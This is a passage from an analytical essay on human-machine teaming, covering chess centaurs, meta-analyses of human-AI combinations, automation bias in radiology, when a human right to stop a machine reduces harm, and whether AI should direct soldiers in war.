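| Driverless cars on city streets | Moderate: mapped but public | Low | Often a few seconds, or longer if the car can stop | Possibly fatal | Machine drives; people advise |
| Driverless cars in freeway work zones | Low: lanes close and officers improvise | Low | Very little at speed | Possibly fatal | California requires a human driver |
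| Soft-tissue surgery | Low: anatomy varies and tissue moves | High | Varies; very little during heavy bleeding | Possibly fatal and hard to undo | Surgeon decides and moves the instruments |
| Household robots | Low: objects and rooms vary | High | Usually plenty | Often small, such as a broken plate | Robot does learned chores; a person steers or does the rest |

Which movements machines have taken over depends mostly on how controlled the surroundings are and whether the task requires physical contact. The harm an error could do is a poor predictor. Machines drive even though a mistake can kill, but robots still struggle to clear a table, where dropping a plate does little harm. The severity of errors and the time available to ask for help matter more for supervision, because they affect how many people must be on call, whether those people can be in another city, and whether a regulator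 will allow the machine to operate.

The contrast between thinking and physical work explains these cases less well. If machines did the thinking and people did the physical work, machines would plan the journey and people would drive, which is how Uber works but not Waymo. Waymo would fit the contrast if driving counted as a problem of perception and calculation, but "physical" would then mean little more than contact, which is already one of the four features.

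The comparison is weak evidence because anyone can choose four features that fit five familiar cases. Waymo's difficulties are better evidence because the car stays the same while its surroundings change. Crossing a junction with working traffic lights is close to a closed task. When the lights fail and a police officer waves cars through, the rules depend on what the officer means. The car then needs human judgement, even though its physical skill has not changed.

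### Are people becoming the machines' hands?

Driverless cars and mining trucks control their own movement, and the people who remain advise or supervise. In surgery and teleoperated housework, the machine acts as the person's hands. These cases don't support a general claim that people become the hands of machines. The claim fits warehouse picking better because the goods vary and must be physically handled, while software can plan the route with little information about the goods or how to handle them.

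Driverless fleets still need people for some physical work. Waymo's reply to Markey mentions mechanics, and its remote staff arrange towing after a breakdown or crash. If a remote check shows that the last passenger left a mess, somebody has to clean it. This work may grow with the fleet, even if the cars need less advice per mile.

Remote helpers supply judgement but aren't in charge of the car. Waymo's system matches each request with an available agent who has the right certification, and the agent then returns to a "work assignment pool" to wait for another. Tesla's remote operators can likewise connect to a vehicle only when internal software assigns them to it. Software therefore assigns work to a Waymo helper much as it does to a warehouse picker, and the car can reject the helper's answer.

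## Do people who check a machine's decisions improve them?

Waymo's cars can reject a remote helper's advice, but in many other systems the person makes the final decision, because designers and employers expect a person to catch the machine's mistakes. Human checking improves results only if people are more likely to overrule the machine when it is wrong than when it is right. Chess players have been testing whether they can do this since 1998.

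### Chess teams that beat the programs

In the first advanced chess match, held in León, Spain, each player could consult a computer program, and the programs mostly prevented blunders. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010) recalls drawing that match 3–3 with Veselin Topalov, a month after beating him 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess. Kasparov had been better at calculating tactics, but the programs now did that for both players.

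In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" chess tournament, open to any combination of people and computers. Teams of people and machines dominated even the strongest computers playing alone. The winners were two American amateurs with three computers, who beat grandmasters using better hardware than theirs. Kasparov credits the amateurs' skill at getting the programs to analyze the right positions deeply. Combining people and programs worked because they made different mistakes. Programs found every short tactical trick but planned poorly over many moves, while strong players planned well but missed some of the tactics.

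*Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* uses a later program, Stockfish 4, to compare the quality of play in the freestyle tournaments of 2005 to 2008 with that of computers playing alone in the same years. Freestyle teams took 42 of the top 50 places in a ranking by how often they played the move Stockfish rated best. Their errors were slightly larger on average than the computers'. The teams had an advantage, but it was less clear-cut than their tournament victories suggest.

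### What happened as the programs improved

*Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) compares the same players' results in ordinary games, centaur games and games between programs that people had only set up. A player one standard deviation stronger than average was about 22 percentage points more likely to win in ordinary chess, but a player's own strength made almost no difference in centaur games. The players had an average rating of about 1,800 and their programs about 3,155, a gap large enough for the program to win nearly every game between them. Draws rose from 39 per cent of ordinary games to 54 per cent of centaur games and 77 per cent of games between programs.

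Correspondence chess players can spend days on a move and may use any program. Jon Edwards won the world championship that ran from 2020 to 2022 with two wins and 14 draws. One win came from an opponent's clerical error and the other from a player who seems to have forfeited nearly all his games. Apart from those two opponents' mishaps, the other 120 games produced a single ordinary win, according to The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022). In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), Edwards writes that he could beat opponents by out-researching them until neural-network programs arrived. So many draws leave a person very little room to improve the result, but they don't prove that the people contributed nothing, since two sides that play almost perfectly will draw whether a person or a program finds the moves.

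A simulation helps explain why a weaker partner becomes so hard to use. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) paired two chess programs: Maia, which imitates strong amateurs, and Leela, which learned by playing against itself. When they chose different moves, a third program, the manager, picked between them. In a test with partners of similar strength, Maia alone scored 40 per cent of the available points against a fixed opponent, and Leela alone scored 35 per cent. With a manager trained to recognise which partner did better in which positions, the team scored 54 per cent.

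When the researchers then replaced Leela with stronger versions, the benefit of teaming shrank and soon disappeared. An "oracle" manager, which could simulate how the game would continue against that particular opponent, still found moments when Maia's move was better, but no manager available in a real game could identify them. A person who checks a machine has to form an opinion and also judge when that opinion is better than the machine's.

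*What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, calls the human partner at this stage an "asymmetric error channel", meaning that the person has far fewer chances to improve a move than to spoil it. It adds that people can still help by choosing and tuning the programs, setting objectives and handling exceptions.

### A hundred experiments

Chess might be a special case, because it is a closed game and programs are so far ahead of people. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together.

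A combination of people and AI can succeed in two ways. Human augmentation means that people do better with the AI than without it. Synergy means that the combination does better than either the people or the AI alone. In one experiment, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and people with the AI's advice 69 per cent. The advice improved people's accuracy by 14 points, but the combination was still 4 points less accurate than the AI alone.

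To compare experiments that used different scales, the researchers divided each difference in average performance by the spread of individual scores. The result, Hedges' *g*, is 0 when two groups perform equally well. By convention, 0.2 is considered small and 0.5 medium.

| Combination compared with | *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of people or AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
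| The better partner, decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better partner, creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The better partner, when that was the person | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better partner, when that was the AI | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

People chose from a fixed set of options in decision tasks and produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image, in creation tasks. The gain on creation tasks could be due to chance, because it comes from only 34 results, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. The researchers suggest that in creation tasks each partner can do a different part of the work, while in most decision tasks both answer the same question and the person then picks an answer.

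Whether the person or the AI was more accurate mattered even more. The team that ran the hotel-review test used the same design for identifying birds in photographs. The AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people 81 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. If the errors were independent, at least one partner had the right answer for about 95 per cent of the birds and 88 per cent of the reviews, so people choosing between their own answer and the AI's came close to the best possible result with birds and fell far short of it with reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues think people who know a subject well also know when to trust themselves. Employers mostly bring in a machine because it is better than their staff, which makes human checks less likely to improve its decisions.

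The researchers had to exclude jobs that neither the person nor the AI could do alone, so we can learn little about such jobs from these experiments. Many of the experiments used short tasks and online volunteers. In over 95 per cent of the combinations, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer, so the results mostly concern that arrangement.

The pattern is the same for generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the earlier analysis for this newer technology, using AI agents to search the literature and extract the figures. Across 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 171 results that also included AI alone, the combination was again worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.35). Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although those experiments may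 have differed in other ways too. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so errors by the agents could affect the totals.

### Following bad advice

One reason human-machine combinations fall short is automation bias. Sparrow and Henschke expect people to defer to machines because of this bias. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two forms of it. In a commission error, a clinician follows wrong advice despite having evidence against it. In an omission error, the clinician fails to act because the system gave no prompt.

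Dratsch and colleagues tested 27 radiologists for commission errors, in an experiment that *Augmentation or erosion?* describes in detail. Each radiologist graded 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. Beside each image was a grade that the researchers had chosen but presented as the output of a new AI product. The first ten of these grades were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

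| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half the images wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The same people read images with correct and incorrect suggestions, so differences between readers can't explain the drop. The effect may be a different size in a hospital, where nobody would buy a system that was wrong 30 per cent of the time and a mistake could harm a patient.

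If the machine made fewer errors, people could become more careless, or the errors could do less damage overall. The experiment can't show which. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a similar pattern among 223 health professionals in a simulated diagnostic study. Correct AI advice made a correct decision ten times as likely, and wrong advice reduced accuracy to well below what people achieved without AI. The tenfold figure presumably refers to odds, since a probability can rise tenfold only if it starts at 10 per cent or less.

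### Leaving good advice unused

People can also lose accuracy by ignoring a machine when it is right. In a 2024 trial, researchers gave 50 doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half could use a language model as well as their usual reference sources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports a median score of 76 per cent for the doctors with the model and 74 per cent for those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

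The doctors with the model evidently got little of that benefit. Some may have read good advice and rejected it. Others may never have received it, because a doctor who types in a short question can get a worse answer than a researcher who enters the whole case. A better way of asking would help only the doctors who never received good advice.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested a voice-based system that made suggestions while the doctor was still questioning the patient. The paper also summarises a later trial in which a language model modestly improved how doctors managed patient care, and other work suggesting that training in using AI increases the benefit. But doctors using the live system also showed signs of overreliance. Getting people to use more of a machine's good advice can make them accept more of its bad advice,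 unless they also get better at telling the two apart.

### A right to stop and a right to command

Suppose a machine must choose between two drugs for each of 1,000 patients. It is right 95 per cent of the time, and a doctor who looks at the same patients is right 85 per cent of the time. Their errors are independent, so the doctor is no more likely to be wrong about the patients the machine gets wrong. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is right:

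0.95 × 0.15 + 0.05 × 0.85 = 0.1425 + 0.0425 = 0.185.

The doctor and the machine disagree in 18.5 per cent of cases. The machine is right in 77 per cent of those (0.1425/0.185). If the doctor's choice always prevailed, accuracy would fall from 95 to 85 per cent.

Now suppose the doctor can't prescribe the other drug, but can stop the machine's choice from going ahead until somebody has done more tests. Giving the wrong drug costs 10 units of harm, and needlessly holding back the right one costs 1. If the machine has a probability *p* of being wrong, going ahead costs 10*p* on average and stopping costs 1 − *p*. Stopping is better when

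10*p* > 1 − *p*, or *p* > 1/11,

which is about 9 per cent. When the doctor disagrees, the chance that the machine is wrong is 23 per cent, so it pays to stop, even though the machine is probably right.

| Who prevails in a disagreement | Wrong drugs given | Right drugs held back | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine | 50 | 0 | 500 |
| The doctor, who chooses the drug | 150 | 0 | 1,500 |
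| The doctor, who can only stop | 7.5 | 142.5 | 217.5 |

In 142.5 of the 1,000 cases, the doctor objects to a correct choice. Each of these objections leads to the wrong drug if the doctor has a right to command, but only to a delay if the doctor has a right to stop. The doctor's judgement is equally good in both arrangements, but the right to stop limits the damage when it is wrong. Even if the justified stops also count as 1 unit each, because those patients wait too, the total would be only 260.

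This also limits what we can learn about human checks from the chess results. A chess player has to move and can't pause the game while somebody investigates, so a player who overrules the program must choose another move. Most of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled likewise had people choose the final answer. These results are good evidence against putting the weaker partner in command, but they hardly test the effect of giving people a right to stop the machine.

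The right to stop a machine becomes less useful as the machine becomes more accurate. In this example, the doctor's right to command does more harm than good once the machine is right more than 85 per cent of the time. Stopping at every disagreement does more good than harm until the machine is right about 98.3 per cent of the time, or 99.8 per cent if a wrong drug does a hundred times as much harm as a delay. Beyond that, the doctor should stop the machine only when unusually sure. Some machines, such as a car in a freeway lane, can't stop without risk.

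Errors in real work are seldom independent, since both partners may find the same cases hard and the machine's answer can influence the person's. A more general test compares how often the person stops wrong actions with how often they stop right ones. If the doctor stops a share *c* of the machine's 50 wrong choices and a share *f* of its 950 right ones, stopping prevents 500*c* units of harm and causes 950*f*. It reduces total harm only if *c* is more than 1.9 times *f*. With independent errors, *c* is 0.85 and *f* is 0.15, so the ratio is well above 1.9.

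The results from Dratsch's radiologists give a rough idea of what happens when people see the machine's answer first. If every departure from a suggestion counts as a stop, the very experienced readers stopped at least 45.5 per cent of the wrong suggestions and 17.7 per cent of the right ones, a ratio of about 2.6. The inexperienced readers corrected 19.8 per cent of the wrong suggestions and departed from 20.3 per cent of the right ones. These figures give a ratio of about 1, but the true ratio could be higher because some readers may have swapped one wrong grade for another. If it was close to 1, a hospital could not use their objections to identify wrong suggestions.

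### What a real check needs

A check works this well only if the person has independent information, enough time, skills kept up through practice and the freedom to refuse. Without these, the person has little effective control.

A doctor who sees only the machine's summary of a case can't notice what the summary leaves out. One remedy is for doctors to record their own judgement before they see the machine's. Explanations are a less dependable remedy. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more as an answer becomes harder to verify, and that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong answers. *AutoAnalysis* found that people performed better when the AI explained its answers. Both findings can be true, because if the AI is usually right, an explanation that makes people follow it more often will improve their average score.

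The time that checking takes is easy to overlook. Someone who must approve 600 decisions in an eight-hour shift has 48 seconds for each. If a proper check takes four minutes, they can check only 120, and if those are chosen at random, they will miss at least four in five errors on average. A company that wants every decision checked then needs five people. If it can't afford them, it should direct the checks to the cases where an error is most likely or would do the most harm.

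People lose skill when they only watch, as Bainbridge found in process plants. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* repeats warnings, largely from opinion and survey papers, that trainee doctors may lose the habit of forming their own diagnoses. It helps to have people practice without the machine and to plant known errors among the real decisions, much as airports insert images of fake weapons into baggage scans. Planted errors keep people alert and let an employer measure how many wrong decisions the staff stop.

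People's freedom to refuse a machine's decision depends on how managers judge the refusal afterwards. In the drug example, 77 per cent of the doctor's stops were unnecessary, but the stops as a whole cut the harm by more than half. A manager judging each stop separately would conclude that the doctor was usually wrong and should interfere less. If each unnecessary stop also lowered the doctor's performance score, the doctor would sensibly approve everything.

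### Blame without control

Suppose the person with 600 decisions to approve lets a harmful one through. The record shows their name, the time and that they could have pressed a button to stop it, but probably not that they had 48 seconds to decide or that their manager had complained about the last three stops. An investigator who already knows which decision was wrong may think the error was easy to spot.

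The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the passengers, the human operator can take the blame for a failure and protect the company that designed the system. Companies can benefit from this without planning it, because a person who signs off each decision is easy to identify, while responsibility for the software, the workload and the targets is spread over many people.

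Sometimes the operator and the company are both at fault. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone and would probably have had time to react if she had been watching the road. They also criticised Uber, which had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking, reduced the crew from two people to one and done too little to make sure drivers paid attention. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

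Investigators would be fairer if they asked whether competent colleagues with the same information, time and instructions would have stopped the machine. If most would have, the person can reasonably take some of the blame. If hardly any would have, punishing that person won't prevent the next accident, because their replacement will have the same screen and the same 48 seconds. The people to question are those who set the workload and decided that one signature was enough of a safeguard.

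## Does the civilian evidence carry over to armed forces?

Sparrow and Henschke expect armed forces to run their depots the way Amazon runs its warehouses, with software giving the instructions. This is the safest part of their forecast, because storing spare parts and rations is much like the work in an Amazon warehouse. They also predict that machines will direct people in combat, where an enemy tries to ruin every plan and following an instruction can get somebody killed.

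### Why drones are a misleading example

Sparrow and Henschke think the success of drones has hidden how badly robots do elsewhere in war. An aircraft meets few obstacles and doesn't have to pick anything up. On land, a robot has to cross mud, snow, sand or rubble while judging which surfaces are safe and what nearby units are trying to do. Armies also need people to move and position heavy weapons, build fortifications and clear buildings. At sea, people load the weapons and service the engines.

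Software can combine drone video, satellite pictures and intercepted signals to find targets almost as they appear and rank them by importance. Critics object that choosing a lawful target requires understanding the context. Sparrow and Henschke reply that the context sometimes makes the choice easy, because every enemy tank or submarine in an area may be a legitimate target.

That works at sea or in a desert but much less well in a city, where a figure in a doorway could be a fighter, a resident or a soldier trying to surrender. Cities are also among the places where people are most needed to do the physical work instead of robots. The case for minotaurs is therefore weaker in street fighting than the difference between AI and robotics suggests.

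The case is stronger for artillery. A crew tows the gun, positions it and loads the shells, while a computer allocates the targets and may also aim and fire. Sparrow and Henschke cite a 2022 press report that Ukraine's army had taken significant steps toward this arrangement. In the US Army War College podcast, Sparrow imagined a submarine whose computer makes all the combat decisions while one or two mechanics grease the engines and reload the torpedoes.

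### How advice could become an order

A machine can come to direct soldiers without being formally put in command. The US Army has been developing a headset that shows soldiers tactical information, and in 2022 it asked companies about adding target detection, mission planning and "AI tactical predictions". The request describes an assistant. Suppose the headset marks a figure in a doorway as hostile. The soldier can see only the doorway, while the software may also have drone footage and intercepted radio messages. If the software has usually been right, superiors may start to treat ignoring it as misconduct, and its advice then works as an order without any change in the rules.

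Sparrow and Henschke take up Thomas Adams's 2001 argument that faster weapons and sensors leave people too little time to decide, so armies may have to hand many decisions to machines. They also expect that identifying targets faster will reduce friendly fire.

Automated identification can cause friendly fire too. *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (Johnson, 2022) recalls that in 2003 an American Patriot missile system mistook a friendly F-18 for an enemy aircraft. Its operators failed to correct the mistake, and the pilot died. One case isn't enough to tell whether such systems kill more friendly troops than they save. That requires comparing friendly-fire rates with and without them, and Sparrow and Henschke don't give those rates.

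### What commanders are supposed to add

Scharre favours centaurs because he thinks AI makes poor decisions in complex, unexpected circumstances and lacks the moral judgement needed in war. In the podcast he questioned Sparrow more than he rebutted him. He accepted that for some tasks, such as driving, the better performer should do the job. But he called decisions about using force the essence of the military profession, and asked whether Sparrow was recommending minotaurs or warning against them. Sparrow replied that he was partly doing both. He said it would be hard in any given battle to refuse a machine that commands better, but that the point of victory is for human beings to lead their own lives.

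Scharre also qualified the evidence from games. A program playing StarCraft has the same units as its human opponent, so it must win by commanding them better. But much of its advantage comes from moving small units with superhuman speed and precision, and developers slow programs down when they want to test longer-term planning. He thought armies would welcome the speed but might reject a strange move that pays off only later, because no officer could explain it.

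Johnson, who teaches strategic studies at the University of Aberdeen, argues that AI cannot replace a commander's understanding at all. He starts from the American strategist John Boyd's OODA loop, in which a fighter observes, orients, decides and acts. Johnson thinks orientation matters most, because commanders use their experience, culture and grasp of politics to work out what they are seeing. Armies often take the loop to mean that whoever completes it fastest wins, but software may report a troop movement sooner without clarifying whether the enemy is attacking or bluffing. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov rejected an automated warning of an incoming missile after the system mistook light reflecting off clouds for a launch.

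Johnson was writing before today's language models, which can process orders, doctrine and political background, and he had in mind narrow programs trained for fixed tasks. Some of his objections also apply to people. AI has almost no data on nuclear war, as he notes, but no living general has fought one either. His argument is stronger on questions such as when to seek peace or which interests are worth soldiers' lives. More data may help predict what a choice will lead to, but somebody still has to decide whether the result justifies the losses.

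He also warns that senior officers with live data from every unit may start to direct small actions from far away. This arrangement would be neither a centaur nor a minotaur. People would still be in command, but junior officers would lose the freedom to adapt and the chance to learn how.

### Battle plans in under a minute

The US Air Force has directly compared planning by machines with planning by military personnel. In September 2025 it held its third DASH experiment in Las Vegas, with personnel from the United States, Canada and Britain and AI tools from six companies. The problems included planning an airstrike, moving aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a disabled navy ship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people typically took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, and 48 per cent of these were viable and tactically valid. The best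 AI tool achieved 97 per cent, and the AI systems could generate a course of action in under a minute.

The gap is large, but the comparison favoured the software because it set the best of several tools against the typical human result. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) adds that the organisers deliberately took participants outside their normal training and put them under stress. They also replaced the classified data participants normally use with unclassified approximations. One participant had two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare. People and machines received the same briefing of about 20 pages, much of which people forgot or misremembered under pressure. The company behind the best tool had already reformatted every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance for its software.

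The experiment also simplified the weather. Militarnyi's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can* reports that AI plans in an earlier test contained subtle errors, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the conditions. In the September test, operators added weather by hand, as events such as a closed airfield, because the simulation couldn't fully include it. The 97 per cent figure therefore doesn't show that the newer tools would avoid the earlier mistake. It also doesn't show that their plans would beat an enemy, because evaluators judged only whether the plans were sound.

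Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project, said none of the six tools was ready for operational use. Producing courses of action is also only one of 13 steps in the project's model for developing a plan that a force can carry out.

Machines can also produce options faster than people can review them. In the previous experiment, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, with accuracy similar to people's, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*. An officer who gave each solution ten seconds would need almost 17 hours to look through 6,000. The commander may make the final choice, but something else, probably more software, will have to choose the few options that the commander sees.

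These published experiments show that AI can draft good options for a carefully prepared exercise much faster than people can, but they can't tell us how well it performs in real operations in 2026. Armed forces publish far less about that.

### "The machine said it was okay"

A general-purpose language model did worse in exercises at the US Army War College in July 2025. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe a Pacific-focused game in which one team of staff officers could use Donovan, a system running OpenAI's GPT-4o. The organisers discouraged its use at first, but as soon as they permitted it, the team asked it for a plan. The plan looked sound but didn't account for limits on resources. The players took 30 minutes to notice, and even then one of them said, "The machine said it was okay." They nearly lost the game because of the delay.

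In another exercise, trainee strategists used Donovan while writing a policy response to a Chinese cyber-attack. Their final proposal was far less aggressive than the system's first recommendation, so people don't always defer. But neither the trainees nor the system mentioned Taiwan, which the person running the exercise considered an important omission. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that such models can't reason about something without precedent in their data, an ability they consider essential to command. The exercise is poor evidence for this, because the trainees missed Taiwan too and it wasn't in their materials. The researchers call their own evidence anecdotal, and GPT-4o was already more than a year old.

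The two sets of results are compatible. The Air Force tools worked from a prepared set of facts about missiles, jammers and aircraft, so their task was fairly closed. The strategists had to decide what the problem included. Machine performance in civilian planning differs in the same way between closed and open-ended tasks.

### What officers would trust

Sparrow and Henschke's forecast also depends on soldiers being willing to rely on machines. In October 2023 Paul Lushenko surveyed senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, the group from which the forces choose their generals and admirals. Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI technology in a large war and rated how much they would trust it. The descriptions varied at random in features such as the technology's purpose and accuracy, how many civilians it killed and who regulated it.

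*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports officers' trust on a scale from 0 to 1. Trust averaged 0.68 when people and the machine shared control and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. Officers also trusted manually operated systems less than shared ones, so trust did not simply rise with human control. Civilian deaths affected trust more than the type of control did, and trust fell to 0.47 at the highest level of deaths. Whether China or Russia had adopted the same technology made no clear difference. This is some evidence against the idea that competition will make officers trust machines, although governments could still order them to use machines they distrust.

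The sample was unrepresentative and small, with nearly 100 usable responses according to *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024). Lushenko repeated the survey with nearly 500 officer cadets, who trusted AI more and were more willing to accept an inaccurate system if it contributed greatly to the mission. If those attitudes last, resistance may weaken as the cadets rise through the ranks.

Lushenko varied how much autonomy the technology had but didn't ask officers whether they would take orders from it, so his results don't show whether they would prefer a centaur to a minotaur. Stated caution may also be a poor guide to behaviour. One War College player defended Donovan's plan after the team had found the flaw.

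### What a warehouse doesn't have to deal with

An enemy disguises objects to fool the software and learns from the results, whereas nobody in an Amazon warehouse disguises the bottles. Suppose a targeting program flags 90 of 100 real tanks and 20 of 100 decoys, so that 82 per cent of its 110 targets are real. The enemy notices which decoys draw fire and replaces the old ones with 500 of that kind, 60 per cent of which fool the program. The program now flags 300 decoys along with the 90 tanks, so only 23 per cent of its targets are real, although the software has not changed. Decoys fool people as well, so an army would need to know whether its officers or its programmers correct the mistake sooner.

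Johnson adds that opponents can corrupt the data an AI system learns from, look for its blind spots and change the rules of the conflict. A retailer can learn from millions of ordinary working days, but large wars are rare and differ from one another. An army training an AI commander therefore has to rely heavily on simulations.

Sparrow and Henschke concede that machines don't yet direct war better than people. They write that machines already would if war were only a matter of moving units on a screen, but simulations can't accurately represent what weapons and units can do, or how the terrain and the people living there will affect them. For example, if a simulation wrongly lets tanks cross a marsh, a program may learn to attack through it, even though real tanks would sink there.

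So the complexity of the physical world, which they say prevents robots from replacing soldiers, also limits a machine that would command those soldiers. This weakens their contrast between machines' skill at planning and their clumsiness at physical tasks, at least for land war. They expect better simulations to overcome this limit eventually. An army could check parts of a simulation against field exercises, but it couldn't check the simulation of a whole war in advance.

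Soldiers who hate taking instructions from a device also can't resign as warehouse workers can, because walking out is an offence. Armed forces could therefore impose direction by machine more easily than a company could, but they would need a better justification for it. They might also struggle to recruit. In the podcast, Sparrow asked why anyone would line up to be "fodder for the machines".

### Sending people into danger

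The case for minotaurs is partly moral. If machine command saves soldiers' lives and helps the side with a just cause to win, a commander who refuses it is accountable for the extra deaths. *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025) similarly argues that rejecting autonomous weapons is ethically problematic if they would cause fewer civilian casualties and less unnecessary suffering than human soldiers. Both arguments are conditional, and the Air Force experiment can't show that machine command would meet the condition, because it counted sound plans, not lives saved.

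Sparrow and Henschke discuss the fear that a machine general would waste lives, for example by using infantry to clear the way for a more powerful robot. They reply that if the worry is about unnecessary deaths, evidence that minotaurs win battles and lose fewer people should eventually settle it. But the number of deaths would depend on the machine's goal. For example, a system told to take a bridge by noon might sacrifice more lives to do so than any officer would have accepted.

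Other objections would remain even if fewer soldiers died. Immanuel Kant held that we must never treat people solely as means, because they have free will. It is hard to see how a machine could show them that respect. Republican philosophers (unrelated to the American party) hold that people are unfree when they live under somebody's arbitrary power. On this view, laws are compatible with freedom if they come from public deliberation that considers citizens' interests. A machine's power seems always to be arbitrary, because a machine can't give reasons or respond to them.

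Sparrow and Henschke see merit in both objections but point out that human commanders also send people to their deaths. Soldiers consent to serve larger purposes when they enlist, and their superiors arguably have arbitrary power over them already. Military necessity can require commanders to give orders they couldn't justify to soldiers as serving the soldiers' own interests. Command by machine therefore seems less distinctive than it did at first.

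I find this reply only partly convincing. Conscripts never consented, and someone who enlisted to serve under human officers didn't obviously agree to serve under software. A captain may share the danger, and can be court-martialled for abusing the position. A language model can now give a reason for every order, but it risks nothing if the reason is bad. Sparrow and Henschke themselves still feel that something would be wrong. They write that putting people under a machine's command seems to express the idea that machines are more important than people, or at least better.

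Bereaved parents would also want to know whom to blame. Sparrow and Henschke suspect that the law will hold somebody further up the chain of command responsible. Nathan Wood, a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, defends a related solution for weapons that select and attack targets without live human oversight. He argues that people can keep clear lines of responsibility and control by setting the operational limits and permitted targets in advance. A general could similarly limit what a machine may order soldiers to do. But those limits would cover only dangers that somebody had foreseen. If an unforeseen danger arose, the law might still hold responsible an officer who had no real chance to intervene.

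Sparrow and Henschke call the military case for minotaurs "remarkably strong", but they don't claim that it settles the ethical question. Settling it would mean choosing between Kant's principle and the view that the right action is the one with the best outcome.

### If armies refused

Sparrow and Henschke think a society that decided machines must not command soldiers would face several urgent tasks. Engineers would have to build robots that can work for long periods in rough, unpredictable places, preferably without also making AI better at command. Philosophers and policymakers would have to explain and strengthen the intuition that machines shouldn't command people. Sparrow and Henschke also argue that if it is wrong for a machine to tell a soldier what to do, it is hard to see how a machine could be allowed to kill one.

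The engineering could therefore conflict with the ethics. If robots replaced the soldiers, nobody would take orders from a machine. But unless people directed those robots, the army would have exchanged minotaurs for autonomous weapons, which are open to the same moral objection.

Governments need to consider whether an international ban on minotaur teams, or on using them in certain roles, is desirable or even feasible. Each country would also have to decide how to respond if others fielded them. A ban would be hard to enforce because a machine's advice can work as an order without any formal change. Inspectors would need to know how long officers had to decide and how often they refused the advice, and few armies would show those records to a rival.

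## Which decisions should stay under human authority, and on what grounds?

A government that wanted to ban machine command would have to specify which decisions belong to people. A warehouse or hospital must do the same when it buys planning software. "Keep a human in charge" is too vague a rule, because it would allow one person to set the target for a shift while software decides everything else. People also want humans in charge for different reasons, and which decisions they would reserve for humans depends on the reason.

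### Authority for whoever decides best

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave probably the best argument for letting authority follow competence. He argued that someone has legitimate authority over you if following their instructions would help you act on your own reasons better than working things out yourself. A driver in fog does well to obey a police officer's signals, since both want to avoid a crash. Raz was writing about people and governments, but a program could pass the same test. Sparrow and Henschke reason similarly about the headset that has more information than the soldier wearing it. Someone waiting for an ambulance wants it to come quickly and has little reason to care whether a person chose which one to send.

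Raz made an exception for matters where deciding for yourself is more important than deciding well, such as whom to marry. Another philosopher, David Estlund, denies that knowing better entitles anybody to rule. For example, a friend who is good with money is not entitled to take over your bank account.

As with function allocation, we can measure competence only against a goal that somebody has already chosen, so competence can't determine who should choose the goal. It is a better ground for giving software later decisions, such as the order of the shelves. Even for those decisions, a less competent person may reduce harm if their only power is to stop the machine, as in the example of the doctor and the two drugs.

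### Someone who can answer for the result

Suppose software sends a warehouse picker past a damaged rack, which collapses. Somebody should explain what happened, compensate the picker, fix the rack and, in a serious case, face prosecution. A program can produce an explanation, but it has no money to pay compensation and nothing to lose if prosecuted. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) describes a responsibility gap as a situation in which no moral agent is responsible.

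The best-known proposal for avoiding such gaps is Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They wrote mainly about weapons, for which governments had begun to demand "meaningful human control" without defining it. They argue that having a person in the loop isn't enough, because that person might only press a button whenever a light comes on. They set two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing.

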